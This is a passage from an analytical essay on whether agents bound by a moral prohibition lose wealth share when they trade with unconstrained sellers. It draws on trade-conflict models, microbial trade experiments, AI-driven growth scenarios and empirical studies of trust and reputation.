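### Why a large country might refuse to trade

The ratio of arms is central to the model by Garfinkel and colleagues. The model has two countries and two periods, the first of which is always peaceful. The countries begin by deciding whether to trade, and they trade only if both agree. Each then divides its income among consumption, saving and arms.

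In the second period, peace continues with probability 1 − q, in which case each country consumes what it saved. With probability q there is a conflict, and both countries' savings go into a common pool. In the simplest version, a country with G arms facing a rival with H arms gets a fraction G/(G + H) of the pool. The conflict can be a war or a settlement that reflects each side's strength.

Trade raises both incomes because each country makes a different input, and production works better with both. The size of the gain depends on how easily one input can replace the other. At the level of substitution that Garfinkel and colleagues use in one illustration, a country x times as large as its partner multiplies its income by

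(1 + x^(−3/4))^(1/3)

For countries of size 900 and 100, this gives the larger one 6% more income and the smaller one 84% more. The smaller country gains more even in absolute terms, 84 against 54, because its product is scarce and so sells at a high price.

The countries also use their incomes differently. Savings are useful in peace, but in a conflict they only add to a pool that the rival can claim. Arms help a country win more of that pool but have no use in peace. Most of the pool comes from the larger country, so the smaller one has a lot to win and little of its own to lose, and it therefore saves little and arms heavily. Garfinkel and colleagues describe this as preying on the larger country's prudence and relate it to what the economist Jack Hirshleifer called the paradox of power.

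Suppose there is a 90% chance of conflict, both countries value the future as much as the present, and equal percentage changes in consumption matter equally to them. Solving the model's equations gives these rounded results:

| | Larger, no trade | Larger, trade | Smaller, no trade | Smaller, trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 900 | 954 | 100 | 184 |
| Consumption now | 403 | 420 | 57 | 106 |
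| Saving | 398 | 408 | 6 | 14 |
| Arms | 99 | 127 | 37 | 64 |
| Part of the pool in a conflict | 73% | 67% | 27% | 33% |

Without trade, the smaller country has a tenth of the income and contributes less than 2% of the savings, yet it would take 27% of the pool. Trade raises that share to 33%. The larger country can consume 17 more now and 10 more later if peace lasts, but in a conflict it gets about 280 instead of 294. The benefits and the added danger almost cancel out, so the larger country has hardly any reason to prefer trade.

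With sizes of 950 and 50, the larger country should refuse to trade, because its income would rise by only 3.5% while its rival's would more than double. Trading would hurt it about as much as losing 3% of its consumption in both periods. If the countries were the same size, each would gain 26% and both would want to trade.

Garfinkel and colleagues prove that whenever there is some chance of conflict, a large enough difference in size makes the larger country prefer not to trade. They find the same result in several other standard trade models. In their numerical work, the larger country is generally willing to trade with a wider range of partners when conflict is less likely or when the two countries' goods are less alike.

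Growth in the smaller country does not always harm the larger one. As the smaller country gets richer, its saving rises by a larger percentage than its arms. Once it passes a certain size, the larger country gains more from what it adds to the pool than it loses from the extra threat. The prospect of future trade can also make a growing rival more valuable. If the countries' goods are different enough, this prospect can remove any reason for the larger country to refuse trade.

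The result still holds when a neutral third country is added, but an embargo becomes less attractive because the smaller rival can still trade with the third country and grow. The larger the third country is, the fewer the cases in which an embargo is better than free trade. This partly supports Snidal. But a blockade, which cuts the smaller rival off from everyone, becomes attractive in more cases as the third country gets larger.

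### Where the model conflicts with Morrow

Morrow's rule fails in the example with sizes of 950 and 50. The larger country gains 34 from trade and adds 29 to its arms. Since it has not spent its whole gain on arms, it should be better off by Morrow's rule, but it is worse off.

The larger country's extra arms do not restore its earlier security. Trade doubles the smaller country's arms from 20 to 40. Without trade, the larger country had four times as many arms as its rival, and keeping that ratio would take another 81, more than twice what it gained from trade. It chooses to buy fewer and accept a weaker position. The gain left after a state has armed is a true profit only if the state is as safe as before.

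The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Morrow makes an exception for very unequal gains and for states that spend heavily on arms, and in the model a country refuses to trade only when the countries differ greatly in size. In an earlier model of disputes over land, oil and water, Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013) found that free trade can increase arming so much that the added cost exceeds the gains from trade. Morrow already allows for that case, but in the newer model the larger country can lose even when part of its gain remains after the added cost of arming.

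The purchase in the running example is much smaller than opening a whole country to trade, and the buyer can bargain over its price. The same model covers it if we treat each side's wealth after the purchase as its income in the first period. The buyer should then pay at most 30 if there is no chance of conflict, about 25 if the chance is 50%, and about 21 if it is 90%. A price of 20 is therefore worth paying even when conflict with the seller is 90% likely.

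## How changed shares affect later prices and growth

The growth equations so far kept the seller's bargaining share, β, fixed as the seller grew richer. But a change in the two sides' shares of wealth can affect the next price. Suppose β starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point for every point that the seller's share of wealth rises above its initial 10%. The seller's share of wealth then levels off at 30%, because β has also fallen to 30% at that point. With a fixed β, it would level off at 50%. If β instead rises by half a point for every point the seller's share of wealth gains, the seller eventually owns 90% of the wealth.

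When sellers have more money, their prices could plausibly fall or rise. They can expand, which makes their service more plentiful and cheaper, but they can also hold out for higher prices. In some theories, size also affects growth directly, so the larger agent's lead grows.

### A service that becomes plentiful

In a model of bacteria, a growing supply can reduce the supplier's own share. Kallus, Miller and Libby (2017), in *Paradoxes in leaky microbial trade*, modelled two types of cell that both need nutrients A and B to grow. Every cell can make both nutrients but has a limited production budget. A type's efficiency at a nutrient is the amount a cell could make by using its whole budget on it. Some of what a cell makes leaks out and reaches its neighbours. The model assumes that each cell divides its budget to grow as fast as possible, given what leaks in from the others.

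A cell needs both nutrients, A and B, and its growth rate is the product of the amounts inside it. The type that grows faster becomes a larger fraction of the population, as in the replicator equation. This changes which nutrient is scarce, and therefore how fast each type grows. This continues until the two types grow at the same rate or one has almost disappeared. When they coexist, each makes more of the nutrient it is better at making, and both grow faster than either could alone.

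Suppose type 1 makes only A, type 2 makes only B, and almost nothing goes to waste. Growth uses up the two nutrients in equal amounts, so the total output of A has to match the total output of B. If n1 and n2 are the two types' fractions of the population, and a_A1 and a_B2 are their efficiencies at their own nutrients, then

n1 × a_A1 = n2 × a_B2

The two fractions add up to 1, which gives type 2's share:

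n2 = a_A1 / (a_A1 + a_B2)

If a_A1 is 1, raising a_B2 from 1.5 to 3 cuts type 2's share of the population from 40% to 25%, even though type 2 has become twice as good at its job. Kallus and colleagues call this the curse of increased efficiency.

This happens because a nutrient matters less when it is plentiful. If type 2 still made up 40% of the population after doubling its efficiency, B would build up until every cell had plenty, and growth would then depend on A. Type 1 cells make A themselves, so they hold more of it than cells that get it only through leakage, and they would grow faster until the supply of A caught up. In a market, the glut of B would lower its price.

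The curse affects only type 2's share. By the same approximation, the whole population's growth rate rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If two populations with these efficiencies started at equal size, the more efficient type 2 cells would be fewer at first but would overtake the less efficient ones by the time the slower population had grown six- to sevenfold.

A single type 2 cell that became less efficient would lose out to others of its own type, even though type 2 as a whole might seem to do best by staying inefficient. Kallus and colleagues simulated many small patches, each founded by two cells, whose descendants grew for a fixed time and then spread out to found new patches. Type 2 cells started with an efficiency of 2 at making B. Mutants with efficiencies of 4, 10 and 20 each replaced their ancestors, although each ended up as a smaller fraction of the total.

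Competing sellers of a forbidden act could be in the same position. As a group they might keep a larger share of wealth by staying slow and scarce, but unless they collude, each one gains by improving. This assumes that buyers need the act in a fixed proportion to everything else, as the cells need A and B. If a lower price led buyers to buy many more acts, sellers as a group would earn more by improving.

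### Trading share for growth

Kallus and colleagues also asked what would happen if type 1 could set type 2's production to suit itself, as some parasites manipulate their hosts' behaviour. Type 1's share rises, but the whole population grows more slowly. In their example, which starts with equal numbers of each type, type 1 has fewer cells than it would have had without control once its numbers have grown more than about 1,420-fold. An economy growing at 3% a year would take about 245 years to grow that much.

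Control is therefore a mistake for a party that wants to be as large as possible in the long run. It may be a good strategy if the total available is fixed, as in Carlsmith's argument about distant stars. In the simulated patches, a rare controlling type could not spread because patches without it sent out more cells. When it started common enough, it drove the other types extinct, which left it no partner to control.

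Tasoff, Mee and Wang (2015), in *An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade*, found a similar conflict between share and growth in bacteria. They grew two strains of *E. coli* together, each unable to make an amino acid that the other released. When they altered one strain to release more, its share of the population fell from 73% to 59%, but after 24 hours it had 380 million cells instead of 140 million. Releasing still more eventually slowed growth as well as reducing the strain's share.

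The bacteria could not demand anything in return for what they released, so the experiment is a better guide to the effects of giving than of bargaining. Tasoff and colleagues point out that an otherwise identical strain that released nothing could invade by living on what the others released. When one strain gains more from exchange, it can become the more common one. *Quartet*, a paper on measuring microbial interactions, reports a pair in which one strain gained more from the exchanged amino acids and suffered less from competition for other food. That strain was more abundant when the two grew together.

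The remaining paradox, which bears on how a prohibition affects joint growth, is that the whole population can grow more slowly when type 2 gets better at making A, the nutrient it makes badly. Small improvements change nothing, because type 2 still relies on type 1 for A. Once it is good enough, each type 2 cell grows faster by making some of its own A, which leaves less of its budget for B. Type 2's share rises, but overall growth slows. In one simulation, type 2's efficiency at making A started at 0.2. A mutant at 0.57 could not spread. One at 0.625 replaced its ancestor and the total population shrank, while one at 0.71 spread and raised the population above its original size.

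An able buyer that performs an act itself for 16, when a seller could do it for 10, wastes effort in much the same way, and a prohibition prevents this waste. In a numerical example by Tasoff and colleagues, a community in which each species had completely lost the ability to make its worse nutrient grew about 30% faster. They compare this loss to a commitment because it stops each species from doing what is best for itself but worse for the community. If the comparison carries over to people, a prohibition could make both sides grow faster while reducing the constrained side's share. But a buyer and seller who can bargain will usually avoid the waste without a prohibition, because both gain when whoever can do the work for less does it.

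### An agent that can do everything its partner can

When one type of cell is better at making both nutrients, it displaces the other completely, even though both benefit from trade. Kallus and colleagues find that both types gain from the exchange at any given mix of cells. This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, described by the economist David Ricardo in 1817, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the better type always grows faster, and because cells reproduce, its share rises towards 100%.

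An unconstrained agent can do everything a constrained one can and more, so it may resemble the better type in Kallus and colleagues' result. They do not discuss prohibitions, so applying their result here is an inference. The match is also imperfect, because the unconstrained agent is better at only one task and equal at the rest.

The model's equations nevertheless imply the same outcome in that case. Suppose both types are equally good at making A, but type 1 cannot make B at all. A type 2 cell could match a type 1 cell's growth by making only A. But nothing can grow without B, so type 2 cells put at least some effort into B, and they do so because it gives them faster growth than making only A. Type 2 therefore grows faster at every mix of the two types, and type 1's share shrinks towards zero.

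In a competitive market, unconstrained agents can stop gaining share once there are more than enough of them to do the forbidden acts. Suppose these acts make up 5% of all work, and the two kinds of agent are equally good at everything else. As long as unconstrained agents can do less than 5% of the work, forbidden acts are scarce and pay better than other jobs. Once unconstrained agents hold even a little over 5% of the economy, some of them have to take ordinary jobs, and competition lowers the pay for forbidden acts to the ordinary level. Both kinds of agent then earn the same, and their shares stop changing.

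The cells get a different result because a type 2 cell can use the B it makes before any leaks out, while a type 1 cell can use only the B that reaches it. The market equivalent is the cost of finding a seller and arranging the purchase, which an agent avoids if it performs the act itself. This cost could be small. If a constrained agent spends 5% of its income on forbidden acts, and arranging them adds 4% to the price, it loses 0.2% of its income. If income is 5% of wealth each year, the ratio between the two sides' wealth would take almost 7,000 years to double.

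Experiments on antibiotic resistance come close to testing the limiting case. Some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys an antibiotic, which also protects neighbours that are less able to destroy it. In *Density-dependent feedback limits the spread of beta-lactamase mutants*, Ruelens, de Ridder and colleagues (2025) mixed two strains of *E. coli*, one of which could withstand about 4,000 times as much antibiotic as the other. They used doses 12.5 to 50 times the amount that normally stops the less resistant strain from growing.

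The weaker strain usually survived anyway, because the stronger one cleared the antibiotic. At the two lower doses, the stronger strain's share settled at about 21%. At the highest dose, its average final share ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the food supply. But in some cultures that began with 10% resistant cells, the weaker strain died out, probably because there were too few resistant cells to clear the antibiotic in time. A constrained majority that depends on a few sellers might face a similar danger in an emergency.

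The weaker strain can persist only if resistance has some disadvantage. Ruelens and colleagues measured growth without antibiotic at 0.185 per hour for the resistant strain and 0.190 for the weaker one. This difference of about 3% is not much larger than the measurement error, but it was apparently enough to stop the much more capable resistant strain from taking over.

*Bacterial cheating drives the population dynamics of cooperative antibiotic resistance plasmids* (Yurtsev, Chao and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier experiment in which the resistant fraction of a bacterial population settled at a level proportional to the antibiotic concentration divided by the cell density, whatever the starting fraction. Resistant cells clear the antibiotic, and their share rose with the amount to be cleared per cell, much as the unconstrained side's share in the market example depended on the amount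 of forbidden work.

A small advantage does not always save the weaker type. In the model by Kallus and colleagues, a type that is much better at one nutrient and only slightly worse at the other still takes over. Constrained agents may likewise need a substantial advantage at something, for example because people trust them, to avoid being displaced.

### Falling export prices

Countries that grow by producing more of the same exports can also drive down the prices they get for them. In *The World Income Distribution*, Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) tried to explain why income differences between countries stayed fairly stable from 1960 to 1990, even though some countries invested much more than others. In their model, each country makes its own range of products and invests its savings in producing more of them. If it invests faster than the rest of the world, the extra supply worsens its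 terms of trade, the rate at which its exports exchange for imports. Investment then becomes less profitable at home, and more profitable in other countries because the growing country buys more of their exports.

In the long run, all countries in the model grow at the same rate. Differences in saving and policy change only how rich each country is relative to the others. Without trade, the same differences would make them grow at permanently different rates.

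Acemoglu and Ventura estimate how strongly foreign demand responds to price. By their estimate, a country whose technology did not improve would have to produce about three times as much to double its income relative to the world's, because its export prices would fall by 35%. With exports at 30% of income, the return on investment would fall by about 12%.

This feedback eventually stops a country from growing faster than others, but only after its relative income has risen a lot. In the model, policies that make investment 10% more rewarding eventually raise a country's relative income by about 66%, with half the adjustment taking roughly 60 years. A seller of forbidden acts with a modest advantage could likewise end up much richer than it started, even if its growth eventually slowed to the buyer's rate.

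Acemoglu and Ventura tested the theory on 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. They found no simple correlation between growth and changes in the terms of trade. But a country that invents better products can grow faster and charge more for them, which would hide the effect. They therefore used only the growth they could predict from a country's initial income, after allowing for schooling and life expectancy. Poorer countries tended to catch up by accumulating capital. For each extra percentage point of this kind of annual growth, a country's terms of trade worsened by about 0.6 points a year (standard error 0.27).

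Excluding the five oil exporters from the sample barely changed the estimate, but made it statistically insignificant at the usual 5% level. Acemoglu and Ventura advise caution because the sample was small and comparisons between countries are hard to interpret. Their method also works only if a poor country's initial income has no separate effect on its later export prices.

A seller's growth lowers its prices in this way only if two conditions hold. First, its products must differ from those of other sellers, because a seller has little effect on the price of something many others also make. Second, its range of products must grow more slowly than its income. A seller that spends its fees on performing more of the same act will push down the price, whereas one that buys farmland or develops new forbidden services may avoid this. In one version of the model, each new product requires its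 own worker, so the size of the workforce limits the range. That limit might disappear if a country could manufacture workers, as some writers expect AI and robots to allow.

### When larger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the gap between larger and smaller economies could widen if AI and robots could do all the work that people do. An economy could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output and then still more labour, so its growth would speed up as it got larger. If each economy followed the same path, the larger one would always grow faster. The essay was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Davidson describes it as speculative.

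The essay illustrates this with a formula for output at time t:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is initial output. The formula describes an economy whose growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy with 50% more output grows 50% faster. The table sets both k and total initial output to 1, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Larger side's share, starting at 55% | Larger side's share, starting at 60% |
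|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 86% |

Most of the change comes late. A side that starts with 60% gains 9 percentage points by time 1 and another 17 by time 1.5. The formula gives infinite output for this side at about time 1.67, so it must stop being accurate before then.

This kind of growth would favour the buyer in the running example, at least initially. A buyer that started with 90% of all wealth would have about 99% by time 1. But years of trade could bring the seller close to half of all wealth, or past it, before growth began to accelerate. A difference of a few percentage points would then decide which side pulled ahead.

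Trade that splits the surplus equally moves shares towards 50%, while size-dependent growth moves them away from it. If each side's growth depended only on its own size and wealth were divided almost evenly, trade would narrow the gap between the shares at the rate σ, the yearly surplus as a fraction of combined wealth. Size-dependent growth would widen the gap at about the rate at which each side is growing. With σ at 1% a year and growth at 3%, the gap would widen.

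Economists disagree about whether growth will accelerate like this, and Forethought notes that most do not expect a large acceleration. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the range of views to different assumptions, such as how many tasks AI will take over and how much the remaining ones will hold back growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the first, advances in each field of research help the other fields, and in the second, higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth explode within six years. Limits on running research in parallel could still delay this, according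 to Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

### Trading blocs and the power to leave

The formula treats each economy as self-contained. Forethought argues that if two countries trade extensively, their growth depends on their combined size, so larger trading blocs, rather than larger countries, grow faster. A buyer and a seller that rely on each other would then grow together, and the larger one would grow faster only if it did not need to trade with the smaller one.

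The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Even if its growth depended on its size, it could not outgrow the other three-quarters trading as a bloc. A country or alliance with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest by excluding them from its trade, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States alone about 70%.

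A majority holder also has a strong outside option, which is to stop trading. This would sharply reduce output because no country makes everything it needs. But if everyone's output fell to a third, the majority holder would still have more than half of what remained and could still outgrow the others. It could threaten to cut off trade to get a deal that avoided the immediate loss and protected its lead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. If output were doubling every year or faster, the loss from a temporary slowdown would soon be small compared with what the majority holder stood to gain.

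In the running example, a buyer that cared only about its eventual share would have a reservation price of 12, the share-neutral price, instead of 30. A seller that wanted only money would still accept anything above 10. The buyer's threat to refuse higher prices is weaker if the seller can find another customer.

A constrained majority may find it harder to stop trading than a country would. Forethought's example of a missing input is the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machinery, which the United States could eventually learn to make. A constrained agent will never perform a forbidden act, so it can stop trading only if it has a permitted substitute or can do without the act. If the act were essential to growth, even a small group of sellers could have the better outside option.

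Excluding others also sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a shared scruple might do the same for constrained agents.

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to make new discoveries, while others can study its products or train their own AI on the outputs of the models it sells. Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying. Copying must also keep up with invention, or the laggard will spend months reproducing technology that is already obsolete. And copying a technology cannot help a constrained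 agent if using it requires an act the constraint forbids.

### Whether AI sellers or their customers keep the gains

Trade in AI services could strengthen either the seller or the customer. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use existing factories to build advanced robots. If only one American company offered this service, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several companies competed, the German firms that own the factories might keep most of the gains. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

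The price of AI services would therefore affect where later growth takes place. American companies might still capture the profits from factories abroad and use them to gradually buy up the world's physical capital. A government that wanted to keep its lead could forbid foreign sales of AI services, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to foreign rivals. Each company gains by selling even if the sales reduce the country's future share, so a bloc of sellers has the same trouble acting together as a bloc of buyers.

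A company with a temporary monopoly might outgrow the world by itself. According to the essay, the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of capital would need nine doublings to exceed that, which would take nine months if its capital doubled monthly but nine years if it doubled yearly. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about one year soon after AI could match people at all kinds of work, and considered it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world this way. A later note in the essay describes fast enough growth as more plausible if AI software has already improved far beyond that level.

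One side can also lose most of its share without selling or buying anything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which human thinking is no longer essential to production. AI systems respect people's property, and both sides accumulate physical capital. People can keep working and trading with each other, but the AI economy grows so much faster that the human share of the total gradually shrinks toward zero.

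The bacterial model has a different outcome because each type needs what the other makes. When type 2 overproduced B, A became more valuable, which helped the cells that made A. An AI economy that can produce everything for itself does not help human workers in this way as it grows.

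## What constrained agents earn by being trusted

Being trusted is one advantage that might stop more capable rivals from displacing a constrained agent. If an agent never lies, others can deal with it without checking every statement, so they may bring it more business and offer better terms. The prohibition would leave the agent better off if these extra earnings exceeded what it loses by paying others for acts it refuses to do.

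### The two surgeons

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a forum post, describes two surgeons in a city with too few organs for transplant. Killing one healthy patient could save several others, but neither surgeon would do it. Andrew finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable. Bob has concluded that the risk of discovery is too great, both for him and for the reputation of consequentialism.

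Most people would probably choose Andrew, because he would have to abandon the whole basis of his morality to kill a patient. Bob would only have to misjudge the risk, or correctly notice that nobody would find out this time.

Bob wants patients too, since he can spend his fees on good causes. So by his own standards, he should acquire Andrew's aversion to murder if he can, and he can remain a consequentialist about everything else. The post recommends this only for rules where the extra trust is worth more than what Bob loses when the rule stops him from doing what would be best. The change also has to be nearly irrevocable, because an aversion that Bob could drop for a good enough reason would not reassure anyone.

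### How much trust would have to earn

In the running example, the buyer's prohibition raises the price it pays by 4 or 7, depending on which theory of bargaining applies. If the buyer earns more than that by being trusted, it ends up with more money than it would have without the prohibition.

It is much harder for the buyer to keep its share of wealth. At a price of 20, the buyer has 910 and the seller 110. To hold 90% of the total, the buyer needs nine times the seller's wealth, or 990, so it must earn another 80 from trust. This holds whenever the two sides reinvest the same fraction of their gains. At a price P, the buyer must earn 10(P − 12) from trust.

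| Price | Buyer's wealth | Seller's wealth | Further earnings needed to keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 918 | 102 | 0 |
| 13 | 917 | 103 | 10 |
| 16 | 914 | 106 | 40 |
| 20 | 910 | 110 | 80 |
| 30 | 900 | 120 | 180 |

The prohibition does not account for all of the 80. An able buyer would pay 13 or 16, and it too would need another 10 or 40 to keep its share.

Earning 80 per purchase is a lot to expect from a good reputation. If the buyer needs the act every year, being trusted would have to earn it almost 9% of its initial wealth in the first year. A buyer that needs the act only once in twenty years would have to earn about 4 a year from being trusted.

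The buyer's share of their combined money also depends on who provides what it earns. Suppose the seller trusts the buyer enough to start a joint project that earns each of them 10. The buyer then has 920 and the seller 120, and the buyer's share falls from 89.2% to 88.5%. To restore its share, the buyer has to earn the money from third parties or persuade the seller to charge less.

### Gauthier and Frank on commitment

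In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier made a general argument for keeping agreements, starting with agents that care only about their own goals. An ordinary maximiser breaks an agreement whenever doing so serves its goals, even if the other side has already done its part. Anyone who foresees this will refuse to make the agreement, and both sides miss out on the gains.

Gauthier proposed that such agents would do better as constrained maximisers. A constrained maximiser does its part in a joint plan if the plan is fair and better for it than everyone pursuing their own advantage, and if it expects to gain given what the others will actually do. It therefore keeps agreements with those who are disposed to keep them, but does not let known cheats exploit it.

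This disposition is more flexible than an absolute prohibition, since a constrained maximiser might, for example, lie to a liar. Gauthier's argument therefore supports an absolute rule only where partners would find exceptions alarming, as a surgeon's patients might.

The economist Robert Frank gave emotions a larger role in *Passions Within Reason*. *Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress* (Anomaly, 2017) uses his example of marriage. Someone who married only for practical benefits might sincerely promise to be faithful, knowing how much they could lose by having an affair. But that loss is uncertain and in the future, while the temptation is immediate. Love makes betrayal painful at once, so it can outweigh the temptation when a calculation might not. On Frank's account, a genuinely trustworthy person would have no wish to cheat even if the world were about to end and nobody could punish them.

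Both accounts have trouble with commitments that turn out badly. Gauthier accepts that carrying out a threat of nuclear retaliation would be irrational, even if making the threat had been useful. Anomaly points out that an agent that never reconsiders may keep a commitment even when doing so leads to disaster, but one that constantly looks for exceptions is not resolute enough for others to rely on.

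### Telling honest agents from cheats

Trustworthiness earns nothing extra if partners cannot detect it. Frank recognised that appearing trustworthy without being so would be even more profitable. A commenter on the surgeon post asked why a consequentialist would not pretend to be a deontologist. One reply was that people are fairly good at reading each other's motives, and that anger at a lie may be harder to fake than calculated disapproval. Another commenter doubted this, because a consequentialist could be just as outraged by the harm a murderous surgeon would do.

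Gauthier assumed only that people have an imperfect ability to tell who will cheat. An example shows how accurate they must be. Suppose a venture pays 10 to each of two honest partners, but a cheat can take 15 from an honest partner who trusts them. If honest people always find a partner, they earn more on average than cheats as long as partners recognise and turn away more than a third of cheats. If partners also mistakenly turn away a quarter of honest people, honest people earn only 7.5 on average, and partners must recognise more than half of cheats for honest people to earn more.

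Repeated dealings and shared information make trustworthiness harder to fake. But partners can reward it only if they can choose whom to deal with, and a patient with only one surgeon available, for example, has no such choice.

Finally, a rule earns an agent trust only if its partners value the rule. A rule against lying directly protects the people the agent deals with. A rule against slaughtering animals protects creatures that can't offer anyone better terms, so it earns trust only if human partners approve of it or take it as a sign of good character more generally.

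### What a credible reputation earned melon sellers

*Melons as Lemons* (Bai 2024) reports a field experiment in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang that measured how much watermelon sellers earned when they could give customers a credible sign of quality. Sweet watermelons look much the same from the outside as bland ones. Sellers could sort them by sweetness better than chance, but customers could not. Households said they would pay 28% more on average for premium melons, yet sellers offered a single pile at a single price.

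The experiment covered 60 sellers in 60 markets during the eight-week peak season. In 40 of the markets, Bai introduced either a cheap sticker or an expensive laser-cut label for marking better melons. Field workers surveyed the sellers daily and tested random melons with a sweetness meter, while 675 households kept diaries of the fruit they bought and ate.

Sellers with the laser label offered sweeter melons, charged more and sold more. Their sales profits were 30–40% higher on average, while sellers with stickers did no better than before. Some sellers also received temporary payments for high quality. When the payments stopped, only those with the laser label kept up the improvement. This fits Bai's theory that a costly label can make customers more optimistic, which gives sellers more reason to earn a good reputation.

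In the running example, suppose the buyer's other business earns 5% a year on its 900 units, or 45. A rise of 30–40% would bring in another 13.5 to 18, which is more than the premium of 4 or 7 but less than a quarter of the 80 the buyer needs at a price of 20. The extra income would protect the buyer's share only if the price were below about 14.

These gains exclude the cost of the signal. In an earlier version of the paper, Bai (2021) estimated that a small seller's extra profit would not cover the fixed cost of the laser technology. When Bai stopped providing it, sellers in every market went back to undifferentiated melons the next season. The experiment tested a promise about fruit rather than a moral prohibition, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what a scrupulous agent could earn.

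Evidence on income is less encouraging. In *Do Trust and Trustworthiness Pay Off?*, Slemrod and Katuscak (2002) used survey data from households in 18 mostly developed countries and found that trusting others raised income on average, while being trustworthy lowered it. Trustworthiness paid better in countries where more people trusted each other. But the survey relied on people to describe their own attitudes, and their descriptions may not match how they behave or how others see them.

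### Whether people trust rule-followers

Experiments with small sums of money test more directly whether moral rules attract trust. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma ...*, asked participants whether a man should open a trapdoor under a stranger, whose body would stop a runaway trolley before it killed five workers. Participants disagreed.

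In the experiment, 168 other participants each had 20 cents, which they could keep or send to someone whose answer to the dilemma they knew. The recipient would get 60 cents and could return any part of it. According to the paper, 69.2% of participants sent the money when the recipient had rejected the killing, compared with 57.7% when the recipient had accepted it. This gap of 11.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The paper's regression implies a gap of 21 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

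The people who rejected the killing were no more generous in return, sending back 33.2% of the 60 cents compared with 34.4% for those who accepted it. Either way, a sender who trusted them got back only about the original 20 cents. At the reported rates, a recipient who had rejected the killing could expect to make about 28 cents from the game, compared with 23 cents for one who had accepted it.

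The rule-followers would therefore have earned more from a reputation they did not deserve in this game. Capraro and colleagues note that partners who kept dealing with such people would eventually learn this, and the advantage would disappear. Anyone can easily express an opinion about an imaginary trolley, so such an opinion resembles Bai's sticker more than the laser label. It is also a poor guide to whether someone will share money, and a rule against lying or breaking promises might be a better one.

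*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), a larger study, challenges the idea that people generally prefer rule-followers. Participants read about a military doctor who could save several patients from a gas leak by venting the gas into a room with a soldier in it. They then decided how many of 10 credits to entrust to partners who had approved or disapproved of venting the gas.

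The 930 people in the main analysis generally placed more trust in partners who agreed with them. Participants who approved of harming the soldier sent about 2.7 more credits to partners who also approved, and those who disapproved sent about 1.5 more to partners who disapproved. Most participants approved, so partners willing to sacrifice the soldier received more trust overall. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, a constrained agent will earn most where its scruples are already common. It could lose business by refusing an act that the people around it consider harmless.

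### The Quaker merchants

Historians have often cited the Quakers, a Protestant movement that began in England in the mid-seventeenth century, as people who became rich by being honest. George Fox, an early leader, recalled that customers sought out Quaker shops because they could send a child there without fear of being cheated. Rivals complained that the Quakers would take all the trade.

Quakers did well in commerce. Sahle (2015), in *An investigation of Early Modern Quakers' Business Ethics*, estimates that they made up at most 1.8% of London's population around 1700 but about 17% of its export merchants. They were less overrepresented among the very rich, making up 2.4% of London's 850 wealthiest merchants. In Philadelphia in 1769, Quakers were at most a seventh of the population but more than half of those who paid over £100 in tax.

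Sahle doubts that a special code of honesty explains this. She compared Quaker writings with other Christians' sermons and with advice books for merchants. Quakers and non-Quakers both urged traders to keep promises, pay debts on time and not take on more business than they could manage. Both also quoted the same Bible verse about owing nothing to anyone except love.

The Quakers also did not enforce their code strictly at first. In *Quakers, Coercion and pre-modern Growth*, Sahle (2018) found from the records of London Quaker meetings that they rarely punished business offences before the 1750s. Quaker businessmen wrote in their letters and diaries about fearing bankruptcy and debtors' prison, but not expulsion from the movement.

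These findings weaken the case that distinctive rules made the early Quakers rich, though they do not rule out profits from a reputation for honesty, deserved or not. Quaker customers may also have preferred to deal with people they knew. The success of other religious minorities in trade suggests that a close-knit group can prosper by sharing information and watching its members' conduct.

### When customers prefer fewer scruples

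A rule can also be stricter than the people it protects would like. *Ethical standards and cultural assimilation in financial services* (Morrison and Thanassoulis, 2016) models a firm whose staff can adopt a profitable new practice that might harm customers. Some staff are utilitarians, and others follow a duty never to harm a customer. A large enough bonus can overcome that duty in anyone who is not completely committed to it.

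Suppose the practice would earn the firm 10 more on average but has a 10% chance of costing the customer 50. The customer's expected loss is 5, so the two sides together gain 5. If the firm cut its fee by 7, it would be 3 better off and the customer 2 better off on average. A utilitarian adviser would go ahead, while a duty-bound adviser would refuse because of the risk to the customer.

When customers understand the risks, the firm's profit falls as its duty-bound staff become more committed, because the firm has to pay larger bonuses or forgo useful practices. Customers in the model are indifferent to how committed the staff are, since the firm sets its fee to take the whole gain. Morrison and Thanassoulis note that customers who received part of the gain would prefer less ethically committed advisers, but they describe this as an extension and do not fully work it out.

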